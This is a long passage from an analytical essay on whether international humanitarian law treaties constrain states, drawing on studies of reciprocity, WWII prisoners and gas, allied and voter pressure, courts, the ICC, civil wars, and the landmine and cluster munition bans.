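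Neither study fully rules out the selection effect. Morrow reads a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. If so, the treaty may reveal that intention without strengthening it. His comparison between one-sided and joint ratification is more useful, because a state does not decide whether its enemy ratifies. A government bound by the treaty responded much more strongly to an enemy that was bound too. This evidence is only suggestive, because enemies that ratify may still differ from those that don't, for instance in how well they control their troops.

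### Prisoners of war in the Second World War

Germany had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, yet a captured soldier's chance of survival depended heavily on which front he fought on. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, about 100,000 prisoners from the western powers died in German camps, or 4% of them, while more than 3 million Soviet prisoners died, or 57%.

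Britain, France and the United States had ratified the convention, but the Soviet Union had not. In Morrow's account, joint ratification and the western powers' evident willingness to treat prisoners humanely gave Germany a reason to do the same. Germany also had to consider its own men, since the western Allies held more of them as the war went on. Both sides came close to a spiral of abuse in 1942, when Germany shackled British and Canadian prisoners after Allied raiders had tied up captured Germans. Britain shackled German prisoners in return. The two governments avoided more violent reprisals and eventually stopped the shackling.

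The eastern front is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it looks. German leaders planned the invasion as a war of conquest and extermination, and ordered troops in advance to shoot captured Soviet political officers. The IILJ draft dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, so it cannot have been a response to Soviet treatment of German prisoners. In July the Soviet government offered through Sweden to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did too, but Germany refused. Its leaders did not want mutual restraint in the east, and a Soviet signature on the 1929 convention would probably not have changed their minds.

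Poland had ratified the convention, but German forces murdered and abused many Polish prisoners in 1939, in a campaign so one-sided that Poland had little prospect of retaliating. Racial ideology, war aims and the number of hostages on each side differed between the two fronts along with ratification, so the gap of 53 percentage points does not measure the treaty's effect.

In the west, the convention probably helped two governments that already had reasons to show restraint. It set standards for prisoners' food and housing, and it let neutral representatives visit camps and report on them, so each government could learn how the enemy was treating its men without relying on rumour. This system would have been difficult to set up during the war.

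### Why the European powers did not use gas in battle

Chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record of any issue in Morrow's data. In the Second World War the main European powers did not use gas against each other in battle, although they had used it on a huge scale in the previous war and held large stocks. (Germany did use poison gas to murder civilians in its extermination camps.)

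The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It covers every method of delivering gas, which closed the gap that Germany had exploited at Ypres. But it does not forbid states to make or store the weapons, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined with reservations that freed them from the ban if an enemy used gas first. For these states, the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first, backed by weapons they could use to retaliate.

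Looking at who did use gas helps to separate the law from the fear of retaliation:

| User and target | Both in the Protocol? | Could the target reply with gas? | Gas used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, from 1937 | No, Japan had not ratified | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Germany, 1941–45 | No, the United States had not ratified | Yes | No |
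| Iraq against Iran, from 1983 | Yes | No, not at first | Yes |

The target's ability to retaliate predicts the outcome in all five cases, but membership of the Protocol does not. Italy is an especially clear case because it gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians but did not use gas against Britain a few years later, although its membership had not changed.

British planning supports the same conclusion. In 1940, when defeat seemed possible, commanders prepared to use mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England, even though using it first would have broken Britain's legal promise. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, extending the threat of retaliation to protect an ally.

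Fear of retaliation is also only part of the explanation. Gas depends on the wind, contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross and slows troops who have to wear masks. In 1915 Germany could hope to gain an advantage before its enemies were ready to respond. By 1939 both sides had masks and stocks of gas, so a first attack was likely to achieve much less. In the model's terms, the temptation to cheat had fallen since the previous war for reasons that had little to do with the Protocol.

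The Protocol itself probably helped by making clearer what was prohibited. A rule against all gas leaves less room for dispute than one that allows some kinds or some uses. An army can also recognize a breach quickly, and ordinary soldiers cannot commit one unless their commanders hand out the weapons. These features made the threat of retaliation more credible, but there is little sign that states would have obeyed the Protocol without that threat.

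### Where reciprocity breaks down

Retaliation can't protect a victim that has no means of carrying it out. The IILJ draft lists 16 pairings in which one side complied well while the other committed frequent major violations. The restrained side consciously decided not to respond in only seven of them. Most of the others lacked the means. North Korea, for example, had no real capacity to answer the bombing of its cities. Deliberate unilateral restraint under heavy provocation seems to be rare.

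Civil wars raise a different difficulty, since rebels cannot ratify a treaty and governments usually regard them as criminals. Both statistical studies leave out civil wars, which Chilton notes have become more common than wars between states. In *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), an essay published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, Bryan Peeler writes that many western governments hesitated to join the 1977 protocols because they doubted that irregular fighters would follow the rules in return.

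Some governments have tried to start reciprocity by protecting captured enemies first. Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that the United States treated captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war. He argues that a state may extend protection it does not strictly owe in the hope that the enemy will do the same. After the attacks of September 2001, officials in the Bush administration used reciprocity to argue for withholding protection. They held that Taliban and al Qaeda fighters had no claim to be prisoners of war because the two groups did not obey the laws of war.

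The law now limits retaliation. Several early treaties applied only if every state in the war had joined them, but the 1949 Geneva Conventions apply "in all circumstances". They also forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, because a reprisal punishes people who had no part in the original crime. An army that obeys the Conventions therefore cannot threaten to respond in kind, and that threat is the main reason armies comply in Morrow's model. Peeler argues that governments still think in terms of reciprocity, whatever the text requires. Ukraine, for instance, presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to the rules and expects the same in return.

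Near-universal membership has also weakened ratification as a signal. Chilton points out that ratification becomes weaker evidence of a government's intentions as time passes. A state that goes to war today learns almost nothing from its enemy having ratified the Geneva Conventions decades ago, as every other state did.

#### Soldiers who act on their own

A government may want to comply with a treaty while some of its soldiers kill prisoners. The enemy often can't tell whether those soldiers acted under orders, so it may retaliate even when they didn't. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) presents a model in which soldiers meet in pairs on a battlefield and fear can spread violations even without retaliation.

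Suppose that a soldier who commits an atrocity against a restrained enemy gains 0.1, minus a personal aversion that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the army. A soldier who is the only victim loses 1.2, and each soldier loses 1 when the atrocities are mutual. Only a tenth of the soldiers would attack a restrained enemy unlawfully. But with these numbers Morrow's equations have three solutions, in which 13%, 77% or all of the soldiers commit violations. The soldiers are equally cruel in all three and differ only in what they expect from the other side, and each expectation proves correct. This is the best argument in Morrow's work for settling the rules publicly before a war begins.

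Officers can punish offenders, but policing an army takes a lot of resources, and a commander who convicts many of his soldiers loses their service. In Morrow's model, a government either deters every violation or ignores them all, depending on how much effort it takes to detect them. The historical ranking of compliance fits the idea that commanders' control matters. After gas, which only commanders can release, compliance has been best for ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing, where officers usually make the decision. It has been worst for the treatment of prisoners and civilians, whom any soldier can harm.

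The worst violations, however, are usually deliberate policy. According to the IILJ draft, breaches by individual soldiers reached the level of noncompliance in 1% of cases, compared with 20% for breaches that the state had probably or certainly chosen. Individual breaches are dangerous more because of the violations they set off. Once one side has committed its first violation on an issue, the estimated chance that the other will commit its own first violation within five days is about five in six. The timing does not prove that the second breach was a response to the first, but it suggests that armies seldom wait for an investigation before responding.

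#### Breaches that promise victory

A side that is about to win has little reason to fear retaliation, because the enemy may surrender before it can respond. Morrow's model of a war as a series of battles adds another reason for it to cheat. A government gains from violations when

value of winning the next battle − value of losing it > d / r

where d is the cost of the violations to the government that commits them and r is how much they raise its chance of winning the battle. Early in an even war, one battle changes little, and the left side is small. When one more victory would end the war, it is at its largest. The model therefore predicts that if a rule has held for most of a war, the winner is more likely to break it than the loser.

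The IILJ draft identifies nine cases in which the first serious violation came after at least a year of war. None of the violators was clearly winning. Two had the advantage, five were in an even fight, one was at a disadvantage and one was clearly losing. These cases do not support the idea that states break the rules when they are clearly winning, or the popular idea that desperate losers do, though nine cases are too few to settle the matter.

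Most first violations come much earlier. The daily risk falls by more than half within a month of the start of a war, which suggests that governments expecting to gain from a breach seldom wait for the end. Morrow also identified 17 early breaches by states that his statistical model had predicted would comply. He judges that at least 11 of these breaches favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. For example, France seized German merchant ships in August 1914 while the British navy kept the German fleet in port, so Germany had little opportunity to do the same.

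## Pressure from allies, voters and courts

When the victim of a treaty breach can't retaliate, someone else has to penalize the violator. Ethiopia could not retaliate when Italy used poison gas against it in 1935, but Italy depended on foreign oil and trade. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted them in July 1936. Its leading members could have done more, but they feared driving Italy toward Germany. A treaty does not remove such fears, though it can give outsiders a rule that the violator has accepted, which makes it easier for them to object and harder for the violator to call the matter an internal affair.

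### Allies and trading partners

The political scientists Benjamin Appel and Alyssa Prorok tested whether this kind of pressure saves civilians. They used Valentino, Huth and Croco's data on wars between states from 1900 to 2003, but looked at whether the states that a combatant depended on had ratified, rather than the combatant itself. They measured this in two ways:

- alliance share = military strength of allies that ratified / military strength of all allies
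- trade share = trade with states that ratified / total trade

A combatant that did 60% of its trade with ratifying states has a trade share of 0.6, whether or not it ratified the treaty itself.

This design avoids most of the selection problem, because a government does not decide whether its allies ratify. Suppose two governments are equally willing to shell towns, but only one buys most of its imports from states that have ratified. If that government kills fewer civilians, its own prior restraint can't be the reason.

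Appel and Prorok found that combatants killed fewer civilians when either share was higher. In models of 148 cases that also control for how similar a combatant was to its partners, the coefficients are about −1.7 for the alliance share and −2.6 for the trade share. Read as changes in the natural logarithm of deaths, they convert as follows:

deaths with a higher share / deaths without it = e^(coefficient × rise in share)

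A rise of 25 percentage points in the share of a combatant's allies that had ratified goes with about 35% fewer civilian deaths, and the same rise in the share of its trade with ratifying states goes with about 48% fewer. A combatant whose allies had all ratified would kill about 82% fewer civilians than one whose allies had not. These estimates are very imprecise. For both allies and trade, the 95% confidence interval for a shift from no ratifying partners to only ratifying partners runs from roughly 10% to more than 95% fewer deaths. War aims mattered more than either share. States with expansive aims killed something like 25 times as many civilians as others, so a government set on conquest could have many ratifying allies and still kill a great many people.

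Whether the combatant had ratified the treaty itself made no detectable difference to the result. If this is right, a government can't escape this pressure by refusing to join.

However, governments choose their partners, and one that values civilian life may prefer partners that do too. Appel and Prorok therefore controlled for whether a combatant and most of its partners were democracies, were European or shared a legal tradition. The results barely changed, though these are crude measures of a government's values. Great powers might also restrain a smaller ally only to avoid being drawn into a wider war. The pattern held in the 98 cases where the combatant had no great power among its ratifying allies or trading partners, although the evidence for trade was weaker in those cases.

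A harder problem is that the allies chose to join the treaty. Appel and Prorok treat ratification as a sign that a state cares about civilians, and they got similar results when they counted only ratifiers from western Europe and similar countries. But a state that cares about civilians might have pressed its ally even without a treaty. The study is therefore better evidence that outside pressure restrains unwilling governments than that treaties create that pressure.

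Whether a combatant's partners have ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions is also of little use in predicting how much pressure to expect now, because every state has ratified them, including those that supply combatants with bombs.

### Voters in other countries

Withholding arms, trade or aid from a friendly government has drawbacks, and a democratic leader is more likely to accept them if voters approve. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, tested whether voters in France, Britain and the United States care how foreigners fight. In 2019, they described a war between an unnamed government and an armed opposition group to 6,258 adults. They told each person that each side's forces had been "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, choosing the word at random and keeping the rest of the description the same.

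Average approval of each side, from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval, changed as follows:

| Country surveyed | Government violates the law | Government follows it | Opposition violates it | Opposition follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Respondents judged each side on its own conduct, and whether the other side obeyed the law made no detectable difference. When asked why, they tended to see compliance as moral and good for a combatant's reputation.

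A follow-up survey of 549 Americans in 2024 varied how much the war mattered to the United States. The law had a larger effect when American interests were at stake. Approval of the foreign government rose from 0.35 to 0.55 when those interests were high, and from 0.43 to 0.53 when they were low.

Respondents were less eager to act on these opinions. On a seven-point scale of economic policy, 1 meant strong support for sanctions, 4 meant doing nothing and 7 meant strong support for aid. Compliance raised the average score for the foreign government from 4.5 to 5.0 in the United States and from 4.2 to 5.0 in Britain. Even a government that violated the law scored slightly above 4, which suggests that the average respondent would rather reward compliance than punish breaches. Support for sending troops was low throughout. The largest increase was in the American survey, where support for sending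 troops to help an opposition group rose from 8.5% to 16%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the conduct itself, because no group of respondents read about the same attacks without any mention of law. People may dislike armies that behave badly, whatever the law says. The experiment is good evidence that a warring party can benefit from a reputation for lawful conduct, but not that the treaty creates that benefit.

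### Voters and their own army

Experiments on a country's own conduct often do separate the two, because they describe the same policy to everyone and tell only some people that it is illegal. Chilton and Linos, in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, review this research, most of which comes from the United States. Typical results are:

| Policy | What some respondents learned | Shift toward the law |
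|---|---|---|
| Torturing captured fighters for information | It violates US commitments under international law | About 6% |
| Solitary confinement | Treaties that the US has signed forbid it | 4% |
| Drone strikes | They violate another state's sovereignty or kill too many civilians | 6–8% |
| Conduct of a war | It conflicts with the rule of proportionality, which limits harm to civilians | 12% |
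| Conduct of a war | The same, and the enemy has promised to obey the law | 16% |

In the study of solitary confinement, mentioning the treaty lowered support by 4% even compared with respondents who read about human rights in general but not about a treaty.

The last two rows of the table come from Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. Adding a moral argument to the legal one did not increase the shift, but adding the enemy's promise did. He concludes that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. This is less encouraging for the victims who most need outside help, because voters seem most willing to demand restraint toward an enemy that also shows restraint.

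These shifts are large enough to matter in a close election, but Chilton and Linos point out several weaknesses in the evidence. Many respondents already know that torture is illegal, so the experiments may understate the law's influence. Studies in Israel and Turkey, where international law is a heated political issue, have given more mixed results, and in some countries appeals to law have backfired. A rise in support from 20% to 30% may also do little to sway a government. In one study, information about the law changed civilians' views of torture but not those of military veterans. Veterans may already have learned the rules in training, but a legal argument that persuades only civilians does not directly change how soldiers behave.

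None of the experiments showed a government changing its conduct. For voters to bring about such a change, they must hear about a breach, believe the report over their government's denial, and care about it more than about prices or victory. Leaders must then expect to lose more by continuing than by stopping. Survey experiments skip most of these steps, since the researcher supplies the facts and nobody contradicts them. Lupu and Wallace acknowledge that false reports of compliance could shift opinion just as true ones do.

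Studies of actual wars give only mixed support to the idea that voters enforce the rules, because Morrow disagrees with Valentino's team about whether democracies that ratify treaties behave better.

Voters may also reward a government just for joining a treaty. Chilton and Linos report that Senegal and Morocco signed investment treaties with the United States in the 1980s but had not ratified them by 1990. An American official told the Senate that both governments were waiting for a suitable occasion for a ceremony. If the main political reward comes from the ceremony, public opinion gives a government a reason to ratify but not to comply.

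### National courts

A court can act even when most voters are indifferent. Simmons developed this argument in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), proposing that treaties affect governments mainly through people inside the country. A treaty can put an issue on the government's agenda, give lawyers a new basis for lawsuits and encourage citizens to organise.

The logic of her account resembles a bet. People join a campaign if

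chance of success × value of success > cost of the campaign

Suppose success is worth 100 to a group of activists and the burden of campaigning is equivalent to losing 10. If their chance of success is 5%, the expected gain is 5, and they do not campaign. If a treaty gives them a legal argument that raises the chance to 20%, the expected gain is 20, and they campaign. A treaty may also lead people to value a right they had not thought of demanding.

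Simmons expected the largest effects in countries that are neither settled democracies nor harsh dictatorships. People in settled democracies have less to gain because they already have most of the rights in question, while campaigners in harsh dictatorships have little chance of success and may be imprisoned. Later research only partly supports the idea that courts make treaties more effective. Chilton and Linos cite one study in which countries with independent judges improved more on certain rights after ratifying, and another that found no such benefit from courts for rights written into national constitutions.

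Humanitarian law fits this account less well than human rights law does. The victims of a breach are often foreigners, who have no vote in the country that harms them and may be unable to sue there. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a government on war and foreign policy.

#### The Dutch case on F-35 parts

A Dutch case shows that judges sometimes act. The Netherlands houses a regional store of spare parts for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that Israel flies. The Dutch government let parts go to Israel under a general licence from 2016 and chose to continue during the war in Gaza. Three organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, sued to stop the deliveries.

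A district court rejected their claim in December 2023. In February 2024 the court of appeal in The Hague reversed the decision and gave the government seven days to stop the exports, because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of humanitarian law. The court relied on European Union rules for arms exports and on the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which requires states to assess such risks. The government stopped the deliveries and appealed. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the appeal judges should not have made the assessment themselves. It told the government to reconsider the licence within six weeks and kept the ban in force in the meantime.

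Few cases come closer to showing that a treaty changed what an unwilling government did. The government defended its stated policy in court and changed its conduct only when ordered to. The exports had continued after the first ruling, which shows what would have happened without the order. But the judges relied on European rules as well as the treaty, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the treaty alone.

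The effect was also narrow. The order bound a supplier rather than the army doing the fighting, and in July 2024 a court declined to extend it to parts sent to the United States that might end up in Israel. Other countries' courts may not issue similar orders. In June 2025 the High Court in London dismissed a similar challenge to British exports of F-35 parts and held that the decision belonged to ministers and Parliament. Dutch judges can apply many treaty rules directly, while British judges generally cannot unless Parliament has written them into law.

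### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002, can try individuals, including leaders, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national authorities are unwilling or unable to do so. A leader who accepts sanctions on the whole country may still worry about prison.

The court has no police, so the chance of arrest is often small. Michael Gilligan's 2006 model, which Bussmann and Schneider (2015) discuss in *A porous humanitarian shield*, suggests that a small chance may still deter some leaders. A ruler who expects to lose power would normally hope for asylum abroad, and even a remote chance of a trial instead makes atrocities somewhat less attractive. The court would then have most influence on leaders who see little net benefit in atrocities, and hardly any on those who gain a great deal from them.

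Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, carried out what they call the first systematic assessment of whether the court deters governments and rebels from intentionally killing civilians. They considered fear of prosecution and fear of losing standing at home or abroad as reasons for restraint. They concluded that the court can deter some governments and those rebel groups that seek legitimacy. In *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, a summary for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, they describe their findings as "just enough evidence to justify the international community's support".

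That modest wording seems right. Members of the court may behave better partly because governments planning atrocities have good reason not to join. Rebels who want recognition might also spare civilians to impress foreign governments, even without a court. A later correction to *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* includes a revised analysis of 260 rebel groups, so exact figures about rebels from the original version need checking against it.

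A threat of prosecution can also make wars harder to end. Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, argues that the court's active involvement raises the risk of punishment for leaders on both sides, which under some conditions changes their incentives to settle. A commander who expects to be imprisoned after the war may prefer to keep fighting. If a court makes a war longer, it could reduce killings in a typical month without reducing the total.

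#### Governments that leave

Several governments have tried to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). In April 2025 Hungary announced its withdrawal while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom it had a duty to arrest under an ICC warrant. In September 2025 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger declared their immediate withdrawal. Under the Rome Statute, a withdrawal takes effect only a year after formal notice and does not cancel duties that arose before then.

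These decisions to leave suggest that governments see some disadvantage in membership, since they would otherwise have little reason to go. But announcing a withdrawal is also an easy way to show hostility to western governments or loyalty to a friend. Hungary did not arrest Netanyahu even though it was still a member, so in that case the treaty failed before the withdrawal had any legal effect.

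Leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not always protect a leader. The Philippines withdrew in 2019 while the court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant and put him on a plane to The Hague. By then he was out of office and his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The court supplied the charge and the place of trial, but the arrest depended on a new government willing to make it. A leader considering atrocities can't know whether a government ten years later will hand him over.

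### Avoiding the formalities of war

Governments can also try to avoid the law without leaving any treaty. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states have largely stopped declaring war on each other and now seldom end their wars with formal peace treaties. She attributes much of this change to the growth of humanitarian law. A declaration of war removes any doubt that the rules for war apply, so governments had more reason to avoid declaring war as those rules became more demanding. Signing a peace treaty similarly amounts to admitting there was a war, and may draw attention to how each side fought it. The United States last declared war in 1942, although it has since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty followed.

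A government gains little legally by avoiding the word "war". The 1949 Geneva Conventions apply to any armed conflict between their parties, declared or not, because the drafters wanted to close this loophole. The political benefit may be larger, since terms like "special operation" or "police action" can keep the public and critics arguing about whether there is a war at all.

The United Nations Charter of 1945, and not only humanitarian law, may have discouraged governments from declaring war. The Charter prohibits most uses of force, so a government that declares war now comes close to admitting a breach. The timing makes it hard to separate the Charter's influence from that of the Geneva Conventions.

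If Fazal is right, humanitarian law changed the conduct of unwilling governments in a way its drafters did not intend, by giving them a reason to drop formalities that had helped to mark the beginning and end of a war. She finds that rebels fighting for their own state, by contrast, often have a reason to obey the law. They want other governments to recognise them, and obeying is one way to look like a future member of the international community.

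### Civil wars after ratification

The evidence from civil wars is less favourable to the treaties. Bussmann and Schneider studied deliberate killings of civilians by governments and rebels in civil wars in 72 countries between 1989 and 2004. They expected compliance to fade over time. They reasoned that when a government ratifies a treaty, the public is paying attention and a breach would be embarrassing. Years later, a different government is in power, few people remember the promise, and everyone has seen other states break the rules without punishment. They call this the treaty inheritance problem, and it contradicts the hopeful view that states gradually absorb the norms they have accepted.

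As they expected, killings by both governments and rebels increased with the number of years since a state had ratified the fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians. For the 1977 protocol on civil wars, killings by rebels also increased, but killings by governments did not change significantly. They describe the effect as small, because an additional ten years since ratification was associated with only one or two more victims.

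Describing the difference as one more victim may understate it. The analysis used the logarithm of deaths, and the difference for governments was 0.32. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio (e^0.32 is about 1.38), so this would normally mean 38% more deaths. In a war where a government would otherwise have killed 1,000 civilians, that would be about 380 more.

But there is a more basic reason to doubt the finding. The main model compares each country with itself over time and controls for years since independence. In a state that had ratified before 1989, years since ratification and years since independence both rise by exactly one each year, so the model can't separate their effects. It can do so only for states that joined during the period, and the whole sample has just three observations from before a state joined the convention: Moldova in 1992 and Eritrea in 1997 and 1999.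 The estimated effect of years since independence on government killings is also negative and larger than the effect of ratification, so for most states the two together imply that governments killed fewer civilians as time passed, not more.

Because almost every state has already joined the convention, the study also can't show how governments would have fought without it. It gives little reason to think that ratification restrains a government in a civil war, but it does not show that long-standing commitments make governments more violent.

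#### What the Red Cross could change

Bussmann and Schneider also tested whether the ICRC could get these promises kept. They found no significant reduction in killings where it had a delegation, or after it had taught humanitarian law to soldiers and police. Its public condemnations had no measurable effect either. In Bosnia, where the ICRC protested 13 times, the researchers found signs that killings led to protests but not that protests reduced killings. It protested 14 times over Darfur, where they found no clear relationship in either direction. They wrote in Good Authority that the organisation tends to speak only after a massacre.

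The effect of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is difficult to judge because it goes where the danger is greatest. Bussmann and Schneider tried to correct for this by using the number of years the ICRC had already been in a country to predict whether it was there in a given year. This method works only if the length of its stay is otherwise unrelated to the violence, but the ICRC may stay for decades because a country's wars are brutal and keep returning.

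During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers attacked people less openly at a stadium and a camp in Cyangugu where the Red Cross was present, according to research by Alan Kuperman. The unarmed Red Cross staff seem to have deterred attackers about as well as armed United Nations troops did elsewhere, perhaps because both were foreign witnesses.

Other researchers have found that public criticism by human rights groups, news media and international organisations can make mass killings less severe. Yet Emilie Hafner-Burton found that publicly criticised governments often switch from one kind of abuse to another. The effect seems to depend on whether the violator needs something from the people watching. Hyeran Jo and Catarina Thomson, whose work Bussmann and Schneider discuss, found that rebels who had a political wing and relied on support at home or abroad were more likely to let the ICRC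 visit their prisoners.

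## Landmine and cluster munition bans without the major powers

Campaigners against landmines wanted to make the weapon so disreputable that even a state that refused to join a ban would find it awkward to buy, sell or use. They relied on this effect, which they call stigma, for both the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty.

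An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode when they land and can kill people years later, as mines do. Members of either treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the banned weapon. They must also destroy their stocks within four years for mines and eight for cluster munitions, and clear contaminated land within ten years, although they can ask for extensions.

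### Leaving the consensus forum

Governments had previously negotiated rules on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 1996 they tightened these rules but did not ban landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa 14 months later and sign one.

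The participating states drafted the landmine treaty among themselves and could adopt it by a two-thirds majority at the final talks in Oslo. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and did not sign after the other governments refused. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 122 states signed in December 1997, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

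Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the new convention. CCW members tried again in 2011 with a weaker draft, which the United States, Russia and China supported. It would have banned only older cluster munitions, and dozens of states rejected it because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had just outlawed.

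Negotiating without the major powers makes a strict text possible, because the states with the most to lose can't weaken it. But it also creates a selection effect. Most of the states that wrote the bans were willing to accept them, so any effect on the major powers had to come from stigma.

### How stigma was meant to reach outsiders

One way the treaties affected non-members was through the market. A manufacturer can't sell a banned weapon to treaty members, and some banks and pension funds refuse to invest in companies that make it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them. It had relied on foreign customers and told investors that the political climate made export approval hard to obtain. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped too.

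The loss of private suppliers made cluster munitions harder for the US government to buy, but a government that wants them can still find another source. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), which presents the findings of the Cluster Munition Monitor, reports that Israel has resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

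Alliances gave the treaties a second way to influence states that had not joined. Members of the cluster munition convention must discourage other states from using the weapon, although NATO governments insisted on a clause that lets them fight alongside allies that have not joined. Allies' objections affected where the United States kept the weapons more than whether it supplied them. It removed its cluster munitions from Britain and Norway after those countries joined, but in 2024 German journalists reported that cluster shells for Ukraine had come from an American depot in Germany, which is also a member.

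Campaigners also hoped to shame users publicly. They publish annual reports on both treaties, based on open sources, government declarations and some field visits. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) takes it as a sign of stigma that Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the convention, protested when enemies allegedly used cluster munitions against them. But a protest against an enemy's weapon is weak evidence of a government's own restraint. Israel accused Iran of a cluster munition attack in June 2025 and signed its contract to make the weapons that September. Cambodia belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty, but while it was complaining about Thai cluster munitions, Thailand was accusing it of laying mines, which Cambodia denies.

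### Stockpiles, producers and casualties

The latest figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), and from Mines Action Canada. Both organisations belong to the campaigns that produce the Monitors.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Members that have finished destroying their stocks | 94 | 42 |
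| Weapons destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions and 179 million bomblets |
| Outsiders that make the weapon or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| Members that used it, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Outsiders that used it in that period | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 |

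No member of the cluster munition convention has used, made or transferred the weapon since joining, as far as the Monitor can confirm. UN News (2025) reports that ten states, all outside the convention, have used it since 2008, and that 18 states have stopped producing it. All of those 18 except Argentina have joined the convention.

Members of the mine treaty have a worse record. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stock, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines. Forces in Yemen laid mines in 2011, when the country was already a member. Still, 157 of the 162 members now report that they hold no stockpile.

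Casualty numbers do not closely follow treaty membership. The campaign counted about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, 3,678 in 2014, 8,605 in 2016 and 4,710 in 2022. The total has risen every year since 2022. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the treaty, accounted for half the casualties in 2025. In Myanmar the army and its opponents are still laying mines, while in Syria people are returning to land that was mined earlier.

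Casualty counts also depend on how well people on the ground can record them, and on weapons that rebels make themselves. In 2024, improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people and factory-made antipersonnel mines 1,540, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The count for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020. Destroying government stocks removes one source of mines but does little to stop an armed group that can make its own.

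### What the bans changed

The Monitor counts 94 members of the mine treaty that have destroyed stocks of mines. This makes it hard to accept the political scientist Daniel Drezner's 2005 claim that most governments that signed the treaty had no mines in stock when they ratified, which he gave as one reason the treaty mattered little. But many of the destroyed stocks may have been small or obsolete, and a government sacrifices nothing by scrapping weapons it no longer wants.

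Finland is a better test because its army had long planned to use mines to defend the country's border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia. The government put off joining the landmine ban for years while it looked for replacements, then joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Given the army's plans, Finland probably would not have given up its whole stock then without the treaty.

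Britain's decision on cluster munitions also looks like a treaty effect. British forces had used them in Iraq in 2003, and the government went into the Dublin talks hoping to keep two types. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, gave up both in the last days of the negotiations, despite resistance from the defence ministry. Britain then destroyed its stock. Because the change came before ratification, a comparison of British policy before and after ratification could miss it.

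#### Governments and rebel groups compared

In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues (2018) looked for a treaty effect in countries with civil wars. Rebels can't join the mine treaty, but since 2000 the organisation Geneva Call has invited them to sign a parallel pledge, the "deed of commitment", and accept visits to check that they keep it. By the end of 2014, 50 groups had signed. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed in 2001, two years before the government joined the treaty.

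Gleditsch and colleagues offer a model of why the rebels might go first. A government earns some reputation, r, by joining on its own initiative. Giving up mines has a military cost, w. If the rebels have signed and the government still refuses, it loses 2r. A government that intends to comply therefore:

- joins before the rebels if r > w;
- joins after the rebels if 2r > w.

With r at 6 and w at 10, the government stays out at first because it would gain 6 and give up 10 by joining. Once the rebels have signed, it would lose 12 by refusing, so it joins. Whether it then keeps the ban depends on how the military value of mines compares with the harm it would suffer if caught using them.

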